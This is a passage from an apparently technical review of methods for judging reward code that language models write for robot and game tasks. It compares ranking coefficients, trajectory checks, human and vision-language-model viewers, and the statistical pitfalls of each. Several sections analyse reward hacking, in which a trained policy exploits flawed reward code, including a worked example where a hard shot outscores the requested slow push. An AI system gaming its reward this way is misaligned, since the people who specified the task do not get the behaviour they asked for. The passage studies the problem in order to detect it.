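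Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, with two rounds of revision. It beat expert-designed rewards on 3 tasks and matched them on 7. Removing the feedback from the trajectory check hurt performance in a test on three tasks. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, but the difference comes mainly from querying the language model 3 times instead of 96.

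CARD compares average reward per step because success usually ends an episode, so a failed attempt can accumulate more reward by lasting longer. Averaging can hide a fault, though, since the learning algorithm maximises the total. In the earlier invented example, where the robot gets a bonus of 1 at every step, touching the target at step 10 earns a total of 20, or 2 per step. Hovering for 50 steps without touching it earns 50, or 1 per step. The code passes CARD's check on these two trajectories (ignoring discounting), but training would favour hovering because its total is higher.

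Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, rank reward code for *offline* learning, in which a policy learns from stored data without acting in the environment. The method needs one expert trajectory and a dataset of unknown quality. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes five reward functions.
2. PROF makes 10,000 copies of the expert trajectory and adds a little random noise to the observations and actions. It leaves the last step unchanged, since noise there could turn a success into a failure.
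3. It runs each reward function on the expert trajectory, the dataset and the noisy copies, and computes a *dominance score*.
4. The language model compares the functions with the highest and lowest scores, suggests improvements and writes five new versions of the best one.

The dominance score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of dataset with return} \le \lambda \;+\; \text{share of noisy copies with return} < \lambda\big),$$

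where $\lambda$ is the expert's return plus a tolerance of 1% of its size. If 90% of the dataset and 96% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold, the score is 0.93.

The tolerance makes sense for the dataset, which may contain other expert trajectories, but it weakens the test. Suppose all episodes last 1,000 steps and the reward code returns 1 at every step. The expert's return is 1,000, so the threshold is 1,010. Every trajectory in the dataset and every noisy copy also has a return of 1,000, so this useless reward gets a perfect dominance score. A language model is unlikely to write exactly that, but walking rewards often include a bonus for staying upright. If the bonus is large enough, differences in the rest of the reward fall within the 1% tolerance.

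PROF's rewards nevertheless worked well in the experiments. On nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, policies trained with them scored a total of 725, compared with 692 for the benchmark's own rewards and 713 for the best rival method. On six maze datasets, the totals were 409, 378 and 401 respectively.

PROF keeps the reward function with the highest dominance score found so far, so another round of refinement can't lower that score. But policy performance peaked after one round on the running and hopping tasks and after two in the mazes, then declined. Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to limited information and the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

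### Rankings from a model or an algorithm

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use recorded behaviour to decide which reward functions are worth training on. A full training run in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The shortened runs the researchers used while searching for a reward still take a fifth as many training epochs.

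In each round, GPT-4o writes a batch of reward functions from a goal stated in words. The system runs them on stored pieces of earlier trajectories, computes a version of TAC for each, and trains agents only on the functions with the highest scores. GPT-4.1 then compares every pair of new agents, using video and trajectory data, and the system uses these comparisons to pick the best agent. A person comments on that agent, the system stores GPT-4.1's preferences, and the next round begins.

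The filter can't help in the first round because there are no stored preferences yet. In later rounds, it always keeps a fixed number of candidates, even if all of them are poor. Like CARD, it compares average rewards, but Ma and colleagues have a better reason to do so, since a long race resembles a task that never ends.

They report that the system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward function experts had refined over time. This is an impressive result, but the system also includes human feedback and selection among trained agents, so the result doesn't show how much the filter contributed. It also doesn't show how often the filter discarded a good reward function.

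Stored preferences can also go out of date. If a person asks for faster driving in one round and more considerate driving in the next, the collection still includes judgements made under the earlier request. The filter may reject code for following the new request. ROSETTA's annotators made sequences of requests, so a similar filter there would need a way to identify which old preferences still applied.

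The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, generates its own ranked policies, so it doesn't need a stored ranking. It measures whether the reward function ranks those policies in the same way. This saves human effort, but an algorithm can rank policies only by some rule. If the rule puts competent policies above clumsy ones, the result shows whether the code rewards competence, but not whether it rewards slowness, unless slowness is also part of the rule.

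### Whose preference the ranking contains

All of these methods measure agreement with a ranking, but only some of the rankings contain the stated preference. For a new request such as "slow it down", the source of the ranking matters more than the formula:

| Method | Source of the ranking | Does it reflect "slow it down"? |
|---|---|---|
| TAC with a person's comparisons | The person who made the request, or someone judging for them | Yes, if they compare the trajectories with the request in mind |
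| TAC in the 2025 study | The benchmark's measure of performance | No |
| CARD | Whether each attempt succeeded | Only if the success condition includes speed |
| PROF | One expert trajectory, chosen for its high benchmark return | Only if someone supplies a slow demonstration |
| Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient | An algorithm | Only if its ranking rule includes speed |
| Gran Turismo system | A vision-language model that compares earlier agents | Possibly, if the model knows the request and can judge speed |

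The high scores that CARD and PROF aim for are therefore evidence that the code suits the benchmark task. In ROSETTA's ball-pushing task, PROF could penalise code for following the request for slower movement. If the expert trajectory were the original fast push, the code would lose points whenever it gave a slow trajectory in the dataset a higher reward than the expert trajectory.

A person's comparisons are the most direct source, but they can be wrong. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient may mislead if the stated rankings don't reflect what the person believes. They also assume that the rankings are consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The person also has to judge the quality they asked for. Someone who asks for a slower robot but ranks clips by how neatly the ball arrives has ranked them for a different request.

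### Recordings with no slow robot

Even a careful person can't express a preference for slow movement if every recording is fast. For example, in the invented speed task described earlier, episodes last 50 steps and the reward is 3 for each step the ball spends on the target. The ball exceeds the speed limit for exactly 10 steps in each of recordings A to D, and never in recording E.

| Recording | Steps on target | Return without a speed term | Return with a penalty of 0.5 | Return with a penalty of 7 |
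|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast, ball stays on target | 40 | 120 | 115 | 50 |
| B: fast, ball later rolls off slowly | 15 | 45 | 40 | −25 |
| C: fast, ball only crosses the target | 5 | 15 | 10 | −55 |
| D: fast, ball misses | 0 | 0 | −5 | −70 |
| E: slow, ball stays on target | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the person has only recordings A to D and ranks them in that order, all three reward functions produce the same ranking and get a perfect coefficient of 1. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every recording's score, so the person can't tell from the scores whether it is missing, too small or large enough.

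We now add recording E, which the person puts first. Without a speed term, the reward still puts A above E, so it gets 9 of the 10 pairs right and its coefficient drops to 0.8. The penalty of 0.5 gets the same score because it is too small to change the order. Only the penalty of 7 keeps a perfect score. One slow recording is enough to detect both the missing term and the weak one.

The only pair the code gets wrong is the one that tests the request, but a coefficient of 0.8 could still pass for a good result because it is higher than all but one of the scores in the Lunar Lander study. It would be safer to report pairs that test the request separately than to average them with comparisons that any version of the code would get right.

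A sixth recording, of a robot that doesn't move, would show the risk of stalling. It earns 0 under all three reward functions, which is more than B, C or D earns when the penalty is 7. A useful set of recordings therefore needs slow successes, fast successes and attempts in which the robot does nothing.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories with qualitatively different behaviour, because a narrow set may miss faults that appear in other behaviour. For their grid world, they took four trajectories each from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores. They also tested how many trajectories were needed. They computed coefficients for 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes and compared them with the coefficients from 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation was 0.83 for 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. This is also a Kendall correlation,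 so 0.83 means that about 9% of pairs of reward functions change order when 12 trajectories are used instead of 1,200.

That result supports using small samples, but only within the range of behaviour the sampling produces. The small samples and the 1,200 trajectories came from the same procedure, so if that procedure never produced a certain behaviour, the small and large sets would have agreed while both missed it. Similarly, Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward looked almost correct under EPIC until the sample included the one spot where it was wrong.

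### Perfect scores and reward hacking

A learning algorithm can try behaviour that isn't in the recordings. It searches for whatever gets the most reward, so it tends to find behaviour that the code rewards too highly. The penalty of 7 gets a perfect score on recordings A to E, but it is the same for any speed above the limit. If the robot hits the ball so hard that it reaches the target in 2 steps and stops there, the return is $48 \times 3 - 2 \times 7 = 130$, compared with 60 for the slow robot. If the simulator allows such a shot, the policy with the highest return does the opposite of what the person asked, and nothing in the five recordings would have revealed this.

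Adjusting code to improve its score on recordings doesn't remove this risk. In their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues use Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient, to learn reward weights automatically. It applies a hyperbolic tangent to each pair's difference in returns, so a learning algorithm can improve the score gradually. They prove that with noise-free preferences, and in the limit where Soft-TAC becomes the original coefficient, the best reward functions are exactly those that match every recorded preference. This guarantee doesn't extend to behaviour outside the recorded pairs.

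In Lunar Lander, agents trained on the learned weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the simulator's default reward. Soft-TAC also largely disregards preferences that the current weights contradict by a wide margin, which helps when those preferences are mistakes. But if only a few of the recorded pairs show the fault that matters, the method may disregard them too.

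Reward hacking is less of a concern in PROF's setting, because offline algorithms learn from stored data and are usually designed to avoid actions that the data doesn't support. A policy trained by trial and error in a simulator has no such restriction. CARD and the Gran Turismo system partly address this by adding trajectories from newly trained agents to their collections. Once an agent has found an exploit, the next version of the code can be tested against it, if the success test or the vision-language model marks the behaviour as bad. But finding the exploit requires a training run, and the revised code may introduce a new exploit.

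A researcher can save effort by inventing some of the recordings. Reward code takes only a list of states and actions as input, so the researcher can write one in which the ball moves at a speed of 3 for two steps and then sits on the target. Running the code on this list takes a fraction of a second and would show that the flat penalty fails. The difficulty is thinking of the hard shot before a learning algorithm finds it.

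## Training a policy and watching what it does

A learning algorithm might well find the hard shot, and anyone watching the trained robot would notice. Training also shows what a reader of the code can only estimate, such as whether a penalty of 0.5 is large enough to slow the robot down. But it tests the code together with the learning algorithm, its settings and the simulator, so an observer can't attribute success or failure to the code alone.

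### Three yardsticks

| Yardstick | Who sets the standard | What happens with "slow it down" |
|---|---|---|
| A known task score | An engineer, before the search for a reward begins | Speed doesn't count unless the engineer included it |
| The code's own success condition | Usually the language model that wrote the reward | A misreading in the reward can recur in the test |
| A viewer's judgement | The person who made the request, another person or a vision-language model | Speed counts if the viewer knows about the request and can see the difference |

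Eureka relies on a known task score. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one and keeps the function whose policy scores highest. It gives the model that function, its score and statistics on each reward term, and the model writes the next batch. In the 2023 paper, Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. This was strong evidence that language models could write rewards that train policies well, but it didn't test whether they understand requests, because an engineer had already put each goal into the score.

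Xie and colleagues trained policies for 17 manipulation tasks, using five random seeds per reward, and judged them with the benchmarks' own success tests. Text2Reward's code did about as well as expert-written rewards, or better, on 13 of the tasks. Six movements by simulated one-legged and four-legged robots, including flips and leg-waving, had no such test, so the researchers watched 100 rollouts of each and agreed on which ones succeeded. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100%.

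These judges had also built the system, and they had to decide what each instruction meant. Lying down scored 98%, even though it was unclear which way up the robot should be. In another example from Xie and colleagues, a robot opens a cabinet by pulling the edge of the door instead of the handle. Both methods pass a success test because the cabinet opens either way, but a person worried about damage to the furniture would tell them apart.

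### Why a new request has no known score

A score such as Eureka's has to exist before training starts. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma in *REvolve*, because anyone who can write a good measure of the behaviour could arguably write a good reward just as easily.

When a task has a clear end point, checking whether a policy succeeds is easier than writing its reward. It takes one line to check whether a ball is on a target, and much more work to write a dense reward that gets it there. This advantage disappears when the request is about how the robot should move. Scoring "slow it down" by average speed, for example, requires choosing between the ball's speed and the arm's, which is the same decision the reward code has to get right.

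Hand-written scores can also mislead on familiar tasks. Hazra and colleagues scored simulated driving mainly by speed and distance from the intended path, with a penalty for collisions. In a test with heavy traffic, a human expert completed all 1,000 steps and scored 0.75. A car trained on REvolve's best reward scored nearly as high, 0.68, even though it lasted only 135 steps on average.

### ROSETTA's video survey

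Srivastava and colleagues instead asked the person who made each request to judge the result. This annotator received one or more videos of newly trained policies, picked the best and filled in a form about that video alone.

For most questions, annotators compared the new video with the previous one and judged whether the robot had followed the request, got worse or changed in ways nobody had asked for. Those who reported an unrequested change also said how they felt about it and whether the robot's behavior directly contradicted their feedback.

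Every annotator then said whether they were more satisfied than with the previous video, and rated the size of the difference from 1 to 5. If $r$ is that rating, the satisfaction score on a 100-point scale is

$$50 \pm 12.5\,(r-1),$$

with a plus for greater satisfaction and a minus otherwise. A score of 50 means no real change, 100 is the strongest improvement and 0 is the strongest disappointment.

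| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 80 | 36 |
| Annotator more satisfied than before | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Average satisfaction score | 76.4 | 92.4 |
| Average success rate of the best policy | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Preferences with a policy above 50% success | 90.1% | 88.8% |

The long tasks had higher average satisfaction but a lower success rate. The satisfied annotators must have given almost all top ratings, because even if everyone who wasn't more satisfied gave a neutral 50, the rest would need to average about 98 for the overall average to reach 92.4. The same reasoning puts the satisfied annotators' average between 81 and 90 in the short tasks. One possible reason is that a stack of cubes is either in the requested order or not, while a push can always be a bit smoother. The difference could also come from how particular annotators use the scale.

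The score measures improvement over the previous video. A mediocre rollout can score 100 after a terrible one, and an excellent rollout may score 50 after another excellent one. In the sequence that ended with the ball spinning in place, one annotator's scores were 87.5, 75, 50 and 100. We can't tell from these scores whether the last video was much better than the first. The form also asked about overall satisfaction, which would help, but the results tables omit those answers. They also omit the answers on whether the robot followed the request, which come closest to measuring whether its behaviour matched the words.

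Srivastava and colleagues also report results by round, apparently for the short tasks, since the long ones had at most three rounds. The best policy's success rate was 94.6% in the first round and 78.1% in the fourth. The share of annotators who were more satisfied was 90% in the first round, 80% in the second and third, and 89.5% in the fourth. The researchers attribute the decline in performance partly to annotators who kept insisting on difficult requests and partly to errors inherited from earlier code.

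The published satisfaction scores aren't entirely consistent. The four rounds average about 80, but the main table gives 76.4, although the other measures agree. The text gives an overall score of 79.0, but weighting the two columns by the number of preferences gives 81.4. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence.

### Which requests the earlier systems handle

Srivastava and colleagues also tested Eureka and Text2Reward with ordinary requests. Each system started from the benchmark's original reward and had one round to adapt it. The annotator then chose among the resulting videos, as with ROSETTA.

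The three systems did about equally well on corrective requests, which ask for better performance of the same task. ROSETTA scored higher on requests that added to the task or changed it, altered the definition of success, concerned how to move, or made sense only in context. Overall, the researchers report 33% higher human satisfaction than with the earlier systems.

A single round suits ROSETTA, which is designed to adapt immediately, while Eureka and Text2Reward were built to refine one fixed goal over several rounds. The comparison shows that good performance on known tasks doesn't carry over to requests that change the task, but it doesn't show how Eureka and Text2Reward would do with more rounds.

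Removing the step that interprets the request lowered ROSETTA's satisfaction score from 80 to 68 on requests that depend on context, and lowered the share of annotators who were more satisfied from 84.6% to 70%. Those requests include phrases such as "other one actually", which skill at writing rewards is not enough to interpret.

### Letting viewers choose the reward code

Viewers in REvolve and ICPL do more than rate the end result. Their judgements decide which reward functions the language model sees and revises.

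REvolve keeps a population of reward functions. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 new ones by changing a term in an existing function or combining terms from two. The system trains a policy on each new function. Ten evaluators then each compare 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos of the policies and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work. Over the whole search, they make 1,400 comparisons.

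Hazra and colleagues turn these judgements into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Everyone starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, A's expected result against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}.$$

After each comparison, A's rating changes by $32(f - E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A new reward function survives if its policy's rating is at least the average for its group.

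For the final test, the researchers recruited people who hadn't taken part in the search. They also tested "Auto" versions of REvolve and Eureka, which replaced human judgements with a hand-written score and automatic statistics.

| Source of the behaviour | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
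| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback helped both REvolve and Eureka in all three tasks. The versions that used it also received comments, so the gain may not come only from better selection. In driving, REvolve leads the expert-written reward by 178 points, which means winning about 74% of comparisons. In running, it leads Eureka by 29 points, which means winning only 54%. Reversing the most recent judgement between two policies changes the gap between them by 64 points, so the lead in running could depend on one person's choice.

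*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) requires less of viewers. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six reward functions, and a person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. The model then receives the reward functions for those two videos, with a record of how their terms changed during training. At the end, the person chooses the best of the five winners. The whole process takes 49 pairwise comparisons, if each choice is counted as a series of them.

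Most of ICPL's results come from a simulated judge, which always picks the policies with the highest and lowest benchmark scores. On most of the nine tasks, ICPL with 49 of these error-free comparisons beat older methods that used 15,000, and it tied with them on the easiest. The older methods train a neural network to predict preferences and start without knowledge of the task. The researchers recruited seven volunteers for the trials with real judges, five of them for five of the benchmark tasks. The table below gives the improvement over generating the same number of reward functions without feedback.

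| Task | Simulated judge | Real judges |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Humanoid | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| Shadow Hand | 39.6% | 13.3% |
| Allegro Hand | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Yu and colleagues report average improvements of 27.4% with a simulated judge and 18.4% with real people, but the quadcopter accounts for much of the second figure. Its score rose from −0.041 to −0.018 on a task where unsuccessful methods score around −1, so the percentage makes a small change look large. Without the quadcopter, the averages are about 21% and 9%.

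Even that 9% gain may not come entirely from human feedback. The trials with people used GPT-4o, while the simulated trials used the older GPT-4. The no-feedback scores are identical in both sets of results, which suggests that they also come from GPT-4. The newer model could therefore account for part of the gain, or make real judges look less far behind the simulated ones than they were.

The other two volunteers worked on a task with no benchmark score, making a simulated humanoid jump like a real person. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, describes one trial in detail. Many policies got the body off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both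 legs and lowering its upper body before jumping.

A score based on height would have rejected that first choice. The volunteer could see that a failed attempt was closer to the goal than a successful jump of the wrong kind, which is the best argument in either study for using human viewers. Afterwards, 17 of 20 new volunteers preferred ICPL's jump to the best one produced without feedback. If they had chosen at random, at least 17 would have picked ICPL's jump about once in 800 times. But all 20 apparently compared the same two videos, so the vote shows that one jump looked better than the other and is much weaker evidence of how often ICPL would produce the better jump.

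### Models as viewers

A vision-language model can replace the human viewer at little cost, as in the Gran Turismo system and RDA, and can review far more rollouts than a volunteer would be willing to watch.

ICPL looked better with a simulated judge than with real people, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing them. The simulated judge knew the exact benchmark score but nothing about style. A vision-language model has the opposite weakness, because it may recognise a human-like jump and still misjudge speed or contact, particularly if it receives a few still frames. The Gran Turismo system reduces this problem by supplying trajectory data as well as video.

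Some behaviour is impossible to judge from video. Yu and colleagues dropped a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell from the footage whether it had obeyed. A model given only the footage would lack the same information.

Before relying on a model as the viewer, a researcher should measure how often it agrees with the people who made the requests, separately for each type of request. A model could agree with people on 90% of all pairs because most pairs contrast a success with an obvious failure, yet be no better than chance at judging whether the robot slowed down.

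### Seeds, settings and training time

Reinforcement learning starts from random numbers, so the same reward code can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next. Suppose that good code trains successfully in 70% of runs and bad code in 40%. If a researcher trains once on each, the good code does better only 42% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.6$). They tie 46% of the time, and the bad code does better 12% of the time.

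In ICPL's no-feedback condition, the final score was 9.5 for the Shadow Hand, with a standard deviation of 2.4, and 23.9 for the Allegro Hand, with a standard deviation of 7.9. This variation reflects differences between reward functions as well as training luck. The Allegro Hand's standard deviation is much larger than the 0.3 improvement that real judges produced on it.

More runs would help, but they take a lot of computing time. Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds because one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. At that rate, seven generations would take about two weeks.

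The learning algorithm's settings can matter even more than the seed. Srivastava and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8 for the short tasks, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 11% of its value. In the invented speed example with a penalty of 0.5, the fast robot earns 115 and the slow one 60 without discounting. With a factor of 0.8, the fast robot earns about −0.6 and the slow one about 0.02, so the same code now gives the slow robot the higher return. But standing still earns exactly 0, so the robot gains almost nothing by moving.

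A viewer who saw that robot stall would probably blame the penalty rather than the discount factor. ROSETTA's long tasks use a discount factor of 0.2. This is workable because each step is a whole skill, such as picking up a cube, but a reward two skills ahead counts for only 4% of its value.

Fixed training settings can also bias a comparison. Text2Reward tuned its settings to make the expert-written reward work as well as possible, then used the same settings for generated rewards. This makes its results more impressive, but some of its failures might disappear with different settings. ROSETTA also chose settings in advance for each environment and used them for every reward function.

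Training time is another such setting. For ROSETTA's long tasks, training stopped as soon as the policy met the code's success condition in at least 90% of test episodes, or after 200 million simulated steps. If the dense reward includes something that the success condition doesn't, such as a gentler push, training may end before the policy learns it.

### Choosing the best before anyone rates it

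From each training run, ROSETTA takes the version of the policy with the highest success rate, as measured by the code's own success condition. The annotator then picks a favourite from the resulting videos before filling in the form.

Suppose that the annotator sees videos of three variants and that each has a 48% chance of pleasing them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three does so is

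$$1 - 0.52^3 \approx 0.86,$$

which matches the overall share of satisfied annotators. The real variants aren't independent, because they are successive revisions of the same code, so the typical variant is probably better than 48%. But 86% describes a system that offers a choice. It would be a mistake to read it as the chance that one piece of reward code satisfies the person who asked for it.

Picking by success rate can also discard the right policy. Suppose the preference is for slow movement, but the success condition doesn't include speed. A later version of the policy that is fast and reliable will then score higher than an early one that moves slowly and sometimes misses the target, so the annotator never sees the slow version.

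ROSETTA's table gives the success rate of the best policy available for each request, which may not be the policy in the favourite video. Only 73% of the favourites succeeded at least half the time, while about 90% of requests had some policy above that level. So the satisfaction and success figures in the same column are partly for different policies.

ICPL's headline scores involve much heavier selection. Each is the best of 150 training runs (six per round, five rounds and five repetitions), and each run is measured at its best moment. The older methods' scores appear to be the best of five runs. If results followed a normal distribution, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of five about 1.2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure reflects the strongest candidate, and say that ICPL's average also beats the older methods. The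 comparison with the no-feedback condition is fairer because both use the same number of runs.

### One video, one viewer

A video shows only one of a policy's attempts. One of ROSETTA's annotators asked the robot to push a green cube next to a purple one, then place a red cube on top of both. The video showed the robot doing this, and the annotator gave it a score of 100. But the policy succeeded in only 60% of test rollouts, so another recording might have received a very different score.

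Watching several videos from different starting positions would reduce this problem, as long as nobody selects only the successes. If a policy fails 40% of the time, the chance that five randomly chosen videos all show success is $0.6^5$, or about 8%.

Viewers also add noise. The annotator who wanted a spinning ball wrote of one video, "Although it was not complete, I enjoyed it", and added that the task was hard. That rollout had scored 75. The annotator seems to have given the robot credit for trying, which is natural but makes the response a poor measure of the reward code.

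People may also change their minds between videos, and these methods give them time to do so. In ICPL, volunteers waited several hours after each choice for new policies to train. Someone who sees a two-legged jump for the first time may start to dislike a style they accepted that morning. In REvolve, evaluators compare policies in pairs, so they don't have to keep a fixed scale in mind as policies improve, but their taste can still change. Yu and colleagues mention inconsistent rankings as a difficulty that their simulated judge leaves out.

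A simple way to measure some of this is to show the annotator an old video again among the new ones, without marking it as a repeat. If its rating moves by 20 points, a 10-point difference between two reward functions doesn't mean much.

### What a rollout implies about the code

The reward code could still be wrong even if the training went well, the videos are representative and the annotator likes the behaviour, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour in the scenes that were tested.

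One of ROSETTA's successes shows how easily this happens. After watching a robot put an apple in a drawer, an annotator asked whether it could pick up the other items on the floor. ROSETTA rewrote this as a request to put the red soup can in the drawer. The new policy succeeded every time, and the annotator gave it a score of 100. The can was the only other loose object in the scene, so the video would look the same whether the code named the can or collected everything. If there were a third object on the floor, code that named only the can would leave it there.

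A policy can also learn a task for reasons that have little to do with the dense reward. In ROSETTA's short tasks, many policies learned to let go of an object, which is hard to learn. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this mainly to the robot releasing the object by chance and receiving the success bonus, not to the reward meant to teach the release. Someone watching would have seen a correct release and had no reason to suspect the code.

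Bad behaviour is just as ambiguous. The car that lasted 135 steps in heavy traffic had been trained on a reward that worked well elsewhere. Hazra and colleagues suspect the fault lies in the part of the policy that processes camera images. It sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, and rewriting the reward wouldn't fix that.

To tell some of these cases apart, a researcher can write or record a trajectory that does what the person asked and run the reward code on it. The researcher can then compare its return with the trained policy's return from the same starting state, using the discount factor from training. In the invented speed example without discounting, a slow, successful trajectory earns 60. If the trained robot stalls and earns 0, the code gives the right behaviour a higher return, and training failed to find it. If the trained robot speeds and earns 115, training worked, and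 the code is at fault because it gives speeding a higher return than the behaviour the person asked for.

The comparison is less informative when the trained policy appears to behave correctly. The policy may earn more reward than every trajectory the researcher thought to try, even if the reward code is wrong. For example, the soup-can reward would pass this check in any scene without a third object.

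## Studies that judged the same reward code both ways

When a policy performs poorly, comparing its return with that of a hand-written trajectory can show whether the problem lies in the training or the reward code. Another approach is to judge the same reward code from its text and from its results, then look at where the two judgements differ. Srivastava and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement for ROSETTA. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) scored reward code for a health programme with a simulator and with a language model, although the language model was also given simulated results.

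### Favourites that usually fail

In ROSETTA, 73% of the policies that annotators chose succeeded at least half the time, and 66% had the highest success rate of the three options. Choosing at random among three videos would pick the most successful policy about a third of the time, ignoring ties, so success rate is some evidence of what people like. But about 90% of requests had at least one policy above 50% success, so for roughly one request in six, the annotator chose a policy that usually failed the code's success condition when another usually met it.

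Some annotators were more satisfied than before even though their favourite policy usually failed the code's own test. Annotators were more satisfied on 86% of the 116 requests, while 27% of their favourites succeeded less than half the time. The requests where annotators weren't more satisfied can account for at most 14 of those 27 percentage points. At least 13 points, or about 15 requests, must therefore come from annotators who were more satisfied.

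Which type of request scored higher also depended on the measure. When people asked for a specific position, such as the right edge of the left bin, the average success rate was 60% and the satisfaction score was 92. When the request made sense only in context, the success rate was higher (73%) but satisfaction was lower (76). One possible reason is that a program has to set a tolerance around a position, so a robot that stops just outside it fails the test even though the result looks fine to the viewer. With a contextual request like "other one actually", a policy can pass the test every time with the wrong object.

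### A copied reward and a gentle push

Srivastava and colleagues describe cases where success is high but satisfaction is low because the code trains a policy to meet a success condition that doesn't match the request. This often happened when ROSETTA mostly ignored an oddly worded request and returned the old reward function almost unchanged.

The version of ROSETTA without the interpretation step shows how this inflates success rates. It passes the person's raw words to the planner and the coder, which often make only minimal changes. Its policies did well on success rate, sometimes apparently better than the full system's, but much worse on satisfaction. On corrective requests, however, they matched the full system's satisfaction, because the success condition should stay the same. So a near-copy of the old code can be a serious error or a good answer, depending on the request. An expert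 with the request and both versions of the code would see which it is in a minute or two.

In the opposite case, the request was to push the ball on the table next to the bin instead of picking it up and placing it. The annotator's favourite video showed a gentle push towards the bin that achieved nothing, from a policy with a success rate of 0. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and placed it.

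Srivastava and colleagues give three reasons. The annotator cared more about the push than about where the ball ended up, but the words didn't make that clear. ROSETTA had set a specific target point because a point is usually easier to optimize than a region, but pushing the ball to this one was hard. Although the reward code did encourage a closed gripper, the bonus for success outweighed the penalty for opening it.

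An expert could easily have rated this code highly, because it contains a target next to the bin and a term for keeping the gripper closed. But the person asked for a push, and the code can give a high total reward to a robot that does something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the code subtracts 0.5 for each step the gripper is open and adds 5 for each step the ball is on the target. A robot that opens its gripper for 10 steps and then leaves the ball on the target for 20 steps loses 5 and gains 100.

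The annotator saw the gentle push partly by chance. ROSETTA shows the version of each policy with the highest success rate, and uses average reward only if no version ever succeeds. A success rate of 0 therefore means that this training run never met its success condition. If any version had succeeded by picking and placing, ROSETTA would have shown that version, and the annotator might have had no push to choose.

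### Combining the two judgements

A judgement of the text and a judgement of the behaviour together narrow down what went wrong:

| | Annotator is satisfied with the rollout | Annotator is dissatisfied with the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find a good semantic match | The code probably expresses the request and training worked. Try scenes where a misreading would lead to different behaviour. | Training failed, a weight is too small, or the person wanted something the sentence left out. |
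| Experts find a poor semantic match | The robot was lucky, the scene hid the error, or the experts misread the request. | The code probably has the wrong goal. Fix the interpretation before changing the training settings. |

The success rate helps separate the causes in the right-hand column. If experts approve of the code but the policy rarely meets its success condition, training is the most likely cause. If the policy nearly always meets it and the person is still unhappy, the problem may be in the weights, the success condition or the original sentence. A poor match combined with a high success rate suggests that the reward was copied.

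The walking reward in *Residual Reward Models* would probably belong in the top right cell, since it contains the right three quantities but gives a robot a high reward for standing still. The researchers froze that reward and never let the language model revise it after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback would have fixed the problem.

The same error can appear in reward code that works and in reward code that fails. ROSETTA's apple-picking robot learned its task even though the code had the wrong gripper height, then failed when the next version kept that height. Anyone who judged the code only by the first video would have approved it and carried the error into the next version.

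We don't know how common each cell is, because Srivastava and colleagues publish averages for the experts' ratings and the annotators' satisfaction but no table pairing the two for each request. Their breakdown by type of request compares satisfaction with success rate, not with the experts' ratings.

On average, experts rated ROSETTA's interpretation of requests higher in the short tasks, but annotators were more satisfied in the long ones. This is only weak evidence that the ratings don't predict satisfaction well, because the two groups of tasks also differ in their skills, templates and objects, and two data points can't establish a relationship.

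A plot of the individual requests would be much better evidence and would need no new training. The plot would have to use ratings of the variant the annotator chose, and the correlation might still be weak because most ratings and satisfaction scores are high. A stronger test would include some code that experts consider poor.

### Reward code that decides who gets a call

ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends pregnant women and mothers weekly automated voice messages about health. Its health workers can phone only a limited number of them each week to encourage them to listen. *A Decision-Language Model for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks in Public Health* (Behari, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) describes a system in which a language model turns a request about priorities into reward code for allocating these calls, then revises the code using simulated results.

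The underlying model is a *restless multi-armed bandit*. Each woman is an "arm" whose state is good in weeks when she listens to a lot of her messages and bad in other weeks. A call changes her chances of being in the good state the following week. The bandit is "restless" because women's states also change when nobody calls them. By default, the reward each week is 1 for each woman in the good state. To favour low-income women, reward code might return 3 for them and 1 for everyone else.

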